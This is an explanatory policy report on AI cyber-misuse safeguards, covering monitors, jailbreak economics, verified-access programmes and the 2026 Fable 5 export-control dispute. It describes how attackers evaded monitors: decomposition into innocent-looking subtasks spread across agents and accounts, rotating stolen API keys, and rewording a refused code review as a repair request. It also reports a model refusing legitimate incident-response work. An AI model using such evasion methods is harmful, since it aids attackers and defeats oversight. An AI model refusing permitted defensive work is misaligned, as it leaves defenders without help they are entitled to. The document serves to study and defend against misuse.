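Legitimate and harmful requests probably overlap less in biology than in cybersecurity. Very few people need detailed instructions for producing a dangerous virus, whereas programmers look for flaws in code every day. A developer can therefore block the most dangerous biology requests without annoying many users. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 also did better on difficult biology cases than on cybersecurity ones. This is only rough support, because the two sets may not have been equally difficult.

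Biology also has dual-use work. For example, some medical researchers need help troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses, and OpenAI restricts that help. But that restriction affects far fewer people than restrictions on finding software flaws.

### Attacks split into harmless-looking steps

In the examples so far, the harm is visible in a single request, at least to someone who knows the user's intentions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this direct harm from decomposition attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that may each look innocent.

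In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the group's software split each attack among separate Claude agents, giving them tasks such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

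Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Talos describes a similar toolkit called Hephaestus, with more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected.

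*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 harmful tasks for agents, each split into about six subtasks on average. Three guard models, which are classifiers for harmful text, checked each subtask separately and labelled about 97 per cent of them benign. If the flags are independent, a guard has only about a 17 per cent chance of flagging at least one of six subtasks (1 − 0.97⁶). The guards weren't exactly wrong, because the researchers had designed the subtasks to be harmless by themselves, and a stricter guard would have to block a lot of ordinary engineering.

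Showing the monitor more than one request at a time works well if all the steps of an attack are in one conversation. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that an ordinary monitor caught nearly all such attacks at modest false positive rates, but only about 20 per cent when the steps were spread across several accounts.

The model that plans the attack doesn't have to be strong. In the same study, an open-weight model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone, but solved 37 to 40 per cent when it could delegate pieces to a stronger hosted model. The hosted model never received the overall goal. An attacker can run the planning model privately, so the company hosting the stronger model sees only the pieces. If the attacker splits the pieces among several companies, none of them sees the full set.

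Brown and colleagues also built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model checks whether together the requests form an attack. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 85.0 per cent of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 4.30 per cent of the harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor interrupted 9.01 per cent of them to catch as many attacks.

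That is an improvement, but a rate of 4.30 per cent would still interrupt 43,000 conversations in every million. Harmless conversations also outnumber harmful ones by far more than 100 to one on a large commercial service, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as the researchers added harmless traffic. They used a small, old model as the judge, so a newer one might do better. The method also unexpectedly caught people testing ordinary jailbreaks, because they reused variations of the same attack under different accounts.

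Criminals can also make it harder to tell who is using an account. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month, accessing the model only through stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software connect to it. The hacktivist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the real owners. If a company bans an account in such a case, it cuts off a victim of the theft, and the attacker can switch to another key.

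### Agents that work for hours

In the espionage campaign, Claude typically spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. The assistant that worked on the surveillance camera platforms took more than 4,200 actions in two sessions. A safeguard has to evaluate these actions as a sequence, because copying a database may be a backup or a theft, depending on what the agent did before.

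A safeguard also has to recognise misuse early enough to stop it. Talos describes a man who understood little about programming and wanted software for flooding websites with traffic. He said he was testing the protection on his home network. The model later began to object, probably because he seemed to be connecting nearly 2,000 Android TVs that he controlled, but it had already built the basic tool. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that an agent usually does some intermediate harm, such as obtaining passwords, several steps before it completes the main task, so a monitor that recognises this harm can intervene sooner. Reviewing accounts the next day would be too late for some attacks that Anthropic investigated, in which criminals went from first access to mass data theft within hours.

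With frequent checks, false alarms also add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000, an agent that takes 500 actions has about a 39 per cent chance of being interrupted at least once. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may pause legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

The length of these tasks also helps defenders. OpenAI estimates that serious help with hacking takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns", and argues that if each turn needs a separate jailbreak, the effort required rises exponentially. If each jailbreak works 90 per cent of the time, an attacker has about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through 50 turns without a failure. An attacker who has to start again after every failure would need nearly 200 runs on average, but one who can retry the failed turn would need only about 56 attempts in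 total. OpenAI's argument depends on failures having consequences, such as a ban or the loss of earlier work. It also doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak that keeps working throughout the task.

Long operations leave patterns that a monitor can look for. After studying 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate their agents rather than in technical skill. It has updated its classifiers and probes to reflect this. Talos gives skill more weight, because the novices in its logs ended up with limited tools that they couldn't improve, while experts built sophisticated ones. Orchestration is probably the more useful signal for a safeguard because it is visible in the traffic. But legitimate companies also run large teams of agents, so orchestration alone can't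 identify an attacker.

### Attackers can check whether an answer works

An unreliable model is much more useful to a cyber attacker than to someone trying to produce a virus, because the cyber attacker can often test an exploit within seconds by running it. Producing a virus requires a laboratory, and it may take days or weeks to find out whether a step worked.

Claude was unreliable during the espionage campaign. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check the results. For exploits, however, the group's software could do much of the checking, because a successful test made the target's computer send a signal back.

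Safeguards that only make a model's answers worse are less useful in cybersecurity, because attackers can often test whether an exploit works. If a jailbroken model writes a working exploit 5 per cent of the time, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tests 50 has about a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one that works.

Anthropic found attackers who had automated this cycle. A group linked to Russian espionage had agents check whether security products detected its malware, then modify it until it went undetected. A Chinese-speaking group had agents look for flaws in network devices, write exploits and revise them until they worked on lab copies of the devices. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. All of these attackers used Claude models less capable than Fable.

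Testing can't make up for a lack of ability or overcome a target's strong protections. In the Talos logs, one operator's tool tried about 1.9 million passwords without finding one that worked. Another operator's agent repeatedly crashed a server but never gained control of it. Testing on a live target is also likely to alert its owner, which is one reason for an attacker to practise on a copy.

### One failure can do more damage

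When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the models could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against well-protected targets. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" capability, the highest level in its risk framework. In September, Astra became the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

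A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra exploited them far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

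For the V8 test, OpenAI ran Astra with the more permissive settings it reserves for approved defenders, so the results show what an attacker might gain by defeating the safeguards, not what ordinary users can get.

It makes sense for a developer to accept more false positives as the possible damage grows. In the bell-curve model with means 4 standard deviations apart, increasing the share of harmful requests caught from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the share of legitimate requests blocked from 5 to 18 per cent. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

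There is little evidence so far that criminals have used the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the investigations it reported for December 2025 to August 2026. However, the public could use Fable for only about two months of that period, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

### What gets easier as models improve

A more capable model can also be better at working out what a user intends. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger usually wasn't clear from any single message. Astra responded safely more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused fewer harmless requests in other tests, so it wasn't simply being more cautious.

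Better reasoning should help with some hacking requests too. The model that accepted the story about former users had evidence that the addresses came from elsewhere, and a more careful model might have noticed. But reasoning can't supply facts that are missing from the conversation. If a user says a server is theirs and nothing contradicts this, even a very intelligent model has to trust them, refuse, or ask for proof that it may be unable to verify.

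Resistance to jailbreaks has risen along with hacking ability in some product lines. Astra refused many more of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks than Sol did, and Anthropic's automated attacker did far worse against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.7. Developers can therefore improve safeguards even on models with strong hacking ability. But Grok 4.5 was no harder to jailbreak into helping with hacking than Grok 4.3, and the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's general ability only weakly predicted its resistance.

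The same ability lets defenders find flaws and fix them before anyone exploits them. Anthropic points out that security professionals and the US government have long considered it beneficial to find flaws and report them responsibly. In July 2026, OpenAI argued similarly for broad public access to GPT-5.6, which was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. OpenAI warned that this advantage might shrink as models became better at attacking, and Astra's results suggest that it has. Defenders also have to get their patches installed in time, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes.

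Overly strict safeguards can deprive defenders of some of this advantage. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this a "safety penalty", citing a breach at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's main cloud-based model refused to analyse forensic data from the attack, which delayed the response. Anthropic classes responding to an intrusion as benign, so a developer that followed its categories would count this refusal as a mistake. Attackers can often avoid such delays. When a model refused to help one of the hackers in the Talos logs look for weaknesses in an app, he switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

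## Reserving hacking ability for verified users

A penetration tester can't prove in a prompt that a client has hired them, but they can give the developer evidence beforehand. The developer checks the tester's identity and line of work once, then gives that account a version of the model with fewer restrictions than the public one. The public version no longer has to allow the tester's work, so the developer can make its safeguards much stricter.

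### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, mostly organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explained that a wider release would need sufficiently strong and precise safeguards, which, as far as the company knew, no developer had yet built. In June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for everyone.

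That October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until recently had only relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. The company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos, and acknowledges that the safeguards on the public models "block most cyber work".

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, introduced in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026). Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screen the public's cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to find unknown flaws, build exploits and refuse less often.

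| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | The same, plus authorised penetration testing |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing systems that people's lives depend on, with the fewest blocks |
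| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to intrusions, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit development, security testing |

Anthropic reviews applications itself. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) reports that individual researchers need a record of reporting flaws to qualify for Defense Access. Anthropic aims to answer those applications within a few days, while applications for Red Team Access take a few weeks. OpenAI verifies identities and requires legal attestations. A criminal can lie in an attestation as easily as in a prompt, but OpenAI will have checked the identity of whoever signs it.

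Approved users still face restrictions. Under Red Team Access, Anthropic blocks work that could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* states that the company's usage policy applies in full at every tier. Participants must also let the company retain their data, which allows it to investigate misuse. OpenAI monitors Daybreak accounts and urges customers who use its coding agent to turn on automatic review, which checks actions that need elevated permissions before the agent takes them.

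### What the completion rates measure

OpenAI tested how often its models respond to advanced cybersecurity requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent of them, and its predecessor GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue and 1.5 per cent with the public safeguards on.

By these figures, GPT-5.6-Cyber is nearly 50 times as willing as Sol under Daybreak Blue, but it isn't consistently more skilled. It did better at turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did best on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

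Removing the classifiers makes little difference to the score (1.5 versus 2.0 per cent) because OpenAI built this test from the kinds of request that Sol has learned to refuse. The test is therefore a poor measure of how much Daybreak Blue unlocks, especially for malware analysis and incident response, which are Blue's main uses.

It also doesn't show how Sol would respond to a user who disguises the request. A criminal who got into a Blue account would have one fewer layer of protection to get past. The remaining layer, Sol's own training, stopped only 59 per cent of OpenAI's known cybersecurity jailbreaks.

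### Stolen accounts, insiders and bad vetting

When access is limited to verified users, an attacker can try to obtain an approved account instead of jailbreaking the model. The attacker might steal the account, apply with false documents, or already work for an approved organisation. An approved account can be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak, because the model works at full ability and there is no need to keep finding new techniques.

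The risk grows with the number of approved users. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the access or losing control of the account. The chance of at least one such case in a year is about 5 per cent with 500 users and about 86 per cent with 20,000 (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). A developer that widens access to help more defenders should therefore expect some failures. Separate tiers limit what each failure exposes, because a thief who takes over a Defense Access account doesn't get everything that Specialized Access allows.

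Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, small devices that users need to log in, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get access. Security keys don't stop a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen API key, as the hacktivist in Anthropic's investigation did.

Monitoring is also harder for these accounts because penetration testers routinely ask for working exploits, which is a warning sign on an ordinary account. The monitor has to look for other signs of misuse, such as a target that doesn't belong to the tester's client, and the developer may not know who the clients are.

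Testing how well the public model resists jailbreaks doesn't measure any of this. Clymer and colleagues suggest having a separate team try to get around the identity checks, which would be a useful addition. The team could apply under the names of invented companies, and the developer could report how many it approved and how long it took to notice that they were fake.

### The cost to defenders

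Many defenders think the public safeguards are now too strict. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that every refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, which is especially harmful during an attack. After the refusal during its July breach, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face could switch quickly because its business is hosting such models, but most organisations couldn't.

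Bianco points out that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. He accepts that guardrails were a reasonable trade-off when hosted models were far ahead of open-weight ones, but thinks open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse, and to either keep a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse.

Anthropic says it knew Fable 5's false positives would frustrate users but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. Both companies mainly address the problem through verified access, and Defense Access and Daybreak Blue both explicitly cover incident response.

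Verified access works well for a security team that applies in advance. It is much less help to a small company that has never heard of these programmes and discovers an intruder, because even a few days is too long to wait for approval. A developer could offer emergency access for incident response, with tight limits on what the model may do outside the victim's own files. But attackers would try to get emergency access too, so the developer would need a quick way to confirm that the person requesting it controls the affected systems.

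Bianco's advice to keep a fallback makes sense even for approved teams, because a hosted model can become unavailable for other reasons, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June. His stronger claim, that attackers face no penalty, is only partly right, because attackers who use an unrestricted model do without whatever ability it lacks compared with the best hosted ones.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

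In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated this difference at six to seven months. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The estimate depends on the tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to a real intrusion.

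AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch's slightly larger figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened again, since Epoch used different tests and a different model. Epoch's figure may also be out of date, because early benchmark results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in November, might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

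Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the model did not refuse when Epoch AI's researchers used it to build browser exploits.

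Better safeguards would have had a limited effect, because users can remove them from a downloaded model. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, one full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

Uren (2026) argued in June that such progress makes the debate about restricting Mythos moot, which would be true if the gap were close to zero. As long as the gap is several months, restrictions still keep the newest abilities from most attackers, and each stronger closed model starts a new period of protection.

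A safeguard on a particular model therefore doesn't have to hold forever. A jailbreak found in the first week could give attackers abilities six months before they could download them in an open-weight model. One found after seven months gives them little, unless the model can still do things that open-weight models can't. Developers should concentrate testing and rapid repair around the launch, and relax the restrictions on an ability once open-weight models have it, because after that the restrictions mainly burden defenders.

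### What six months of patching is worth

The delay is useful only if defenders fix flaws during it. Suppose they close half of the remaining flaws every h months. After a delay of L months, the share still open is

share open = 2^(−L/h)

With a delay (L) of 6.5 months, 22 per cent of the flaws are still open when attackers catch up if h is 3 months, and 69 per cent if h is 12 months. This share depends only on the ratio of L to h, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the delay.

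Some defenders have used the time well. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities the team found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier collaboration using Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes.

Progress is harder to judge across all the software that Glasswing partners examined. By Anthropic's count, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. But Blanco cites a calculation by The Register, based on Anthropic's figures, in which only 516 of 5,674 confirmed flaws, or 9 per cent, were listed as patched. Anthropic replies that patches are undercounted because fewer than half of the partners reported how many there were. Still, Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that the project hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

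The number of flaws found is a poor measure of the benefit, because attackers never use most of them. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck tracked 225 vulnerabilities linked to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited fewer than 0.5 per cent of them, or at most one. That share could rise as better models make exploits easier to write.

Patches can also help attackers, because a published fix reveals the flaw before many users have installed it. The period when those users remain vulnerable is known as the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each of six Firefox versions came out. For all six, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took no more than 48 hours.

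Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation and experiments. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed.

The result weakens the case for early access, because exploiting a flaw from its patch can be easier than finding it. If a Glasswing partner uses Mythos to find a flaw that no open-weight model could have found, the published fix may let one exploit it. The six or seven months then no longer protect the program's users, whose safety depends on how quickly they get the update. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers release fixes faster and keep them private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours.

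## Who decides when safeguards are good enough

Before the public can use a model that is good at hacking, someone has to decide that its safeguards are strong enough. Anthropic made that decision about Fable 5 in June 2026, and the US government overruled it three days after the release.

### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on June 9, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

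On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new classifier against Amazon's technique. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

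### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. According to her account, quoted in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026), the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked for that instead. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, using several steps and some manual work.

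A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for flaws. A script that tests a patch may also have to trigger the flaw in the unpatched program, much as a demonstration exploit does. This may be why Moussouris describes tests of patches, while Anthropic says the model once produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Moussouris does not think the researchers bypassed anything. She calls finding, fixing and testing flaws "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that she predicted any attempt to close the gap would only weaken the model for defenders. She was partly right, because Anthropic's fix caused false positives for defenders, but it also blocked the technique.

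Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, so she is not fully independent. But about 100 security professionals, including people at Nvidia, Google and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting her conclusion. The letter, organised by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, argued that models like Mythos are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that several other models could review code in the same way.

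Anthropic's tests with weaker models support this, at least for the flaws in the report. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that GPT-5.5 could already do any single attack step that Mythos can, and that Mythos is dangerous because it can combine the steps. If so, a technique that only gets individual flaws fixed reveals little of that ability. But this is an outsider's estimate, and officials had less than a day to work it out.

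### The government's reasons

Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Kahn could not establish why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to raise its concern, which makes the concern somewhat more credible.

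Officials gave several reasons for the controls. According to Fortune (2026), they insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, even after Anthropic told them that other models could do the same. One official told Axios that the government did not consider other models a national security threat because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos. In Axios' *Scoop* of June 12, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

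Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. If that was the main worry, a better classifier on Fable would not have solved it, because Mythos has a separate and much smaller group of users.

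Some officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. One told Fox Business that the company's response had damaged the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the export controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic says the government gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat.

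There is a reasonable argument for the government's caution, but it supports a pause of only days. A simple change of wording had got past unusually strict safeguards within three days, the model they protected was better at hacking than any other, and nobody could be sure that night how much further the technique would go. A short pause while experts found out would have been a modest burden. The case for a longer one weakened once less capable models had reproduced the results. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the old safeguards caused an emergency.

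Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He referred questions about the analysis to CAISI and said other departments had not reviewed the decision because the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). Outsiders can't compare the government's evaluation with Anthropic's tests unless the government publishes it.

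Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that this hostility raised doubts about the government's motives. The public record doesn't show how much the hostility mattered, which is a good reason to set the criteria before a dispute starts.

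### Does one standard explain the treatment of GPT-5.6?

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 at the time of these events. At the government's request, it first released the model on June 26 as a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that the government had to approve each customer before it got access. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it publicly on July 9.

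| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Known weakness | The narrow technique in the Amazon report | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of AISI's tests |
| Hacking ability of the underlying model | The highest of any model | Probably between GPT-5.5 and Mythos |
| Response to the government's request | Declined to withdraw the model | Agreed to a limited preview |
| Period without general access | June 12 to July 1 | June 26 to July 9 |

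A standard based on resistance to jailbreaks can't explain both decisions. The government stopped a model with a known narrow jailbreak, then raised no public objection to GPT-5.6, for which AISI had found universal jailbreaks and expected to find more. AISI's results for the two models aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI had dealt with the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but the published tests give no evidence that GPT-5.6 was harder to jailbreak.

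A standard based on the model's ability works better. If only models at or above the level of Mythos threaten national security, a jailbreak of Sol matters less, however broad it is. Mowshowitz guesses that Sol's hacking ability was about a third of the way from GPT-5.5's to Mythos's. Judging jailbreaks by what they let people do is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the government wanted a staggered release for a model below that level, or why Fable 5 could return even though its underlying model was as capable as before.

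Cooperation with the government explains more of the pattern. OpenAI accepted a limited release, though it said this was not how it preferred to launch models, and was able to launch publicly within two weeks. Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 and received a legal order. The controls ended after weeks of meetings, a new classifier, and promises from Anthropic to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

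The most likely explanation is a mixture of the two. The government worried most about models with Mythos's abilities, and wanted developers of strong models to work with it before release. Developers can't tell from either concern how long their safeguards must withstand an expert, or which jailbreaks justify a recall. Anthropic argued in June that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to every developer. That is probably true, since every system has such jailbreaks, but officials had said they were applying the rule only to the most capable models.

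### What US law requires

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2, a week before the release of Fable 5. The order leaves open who decides when safeguards are good enough. Its opening section says that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order tells agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to powerful models before release. Officials and developers would also choose trusted partners for early access "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure".

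The government gets up to 30 days with a model before those partners receive it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a rejected May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is plenty of time to find serious weaknesses, since AISI often found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. It may not be enough time to fix them and test again.

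Ropes & Gray (2026) call the order voluntary in form but note that it creates considerable machinery, including classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans and says the framework could become the basis for stronger federal oversight. Secret benchmarks make sense if the tasks would help attackers, but the public then can't check whether the government judges every company's models the same way.

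The order also rules out a mandatory federal licence for releasing a model. After Axios' *Scoop* of July 8 reported that the government had approved GPT-5.6, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release. Yet Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an approval process involving Lutnick. One person familiar with the Fable case told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Kessler came close to agreeing when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

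It is doubtful that those tools would survive a legal challenge. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department applied this idea to people using Fable over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that these users send prompts and receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code. In 2016 the department's own export control bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release.

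The government could reply that access lets foreign laboratories copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay compares this with ordinary software. Someone can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, but the rules don't count giving the compiled version to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The letter also restricted access for every foreign national, although the provision it relied on concerns military intelligence users from particular countries.

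The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to decide. A group of House members had also questioned the new use of these powers in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). If the powers do not cover online access, the voluntary framework is much weaker, because a developer could refuse to cooperate and keep its model online.

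### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act has binding rules on resistance to attack, but doesn't set a pass mark either. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires them to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This wording fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks, because the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually an authorised user.

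An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Some now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law begin on August 2, 2028. A recruiter in the EU whose software follows instructions hidden in a CV therefore can't rely on Article 15 for at least another year.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

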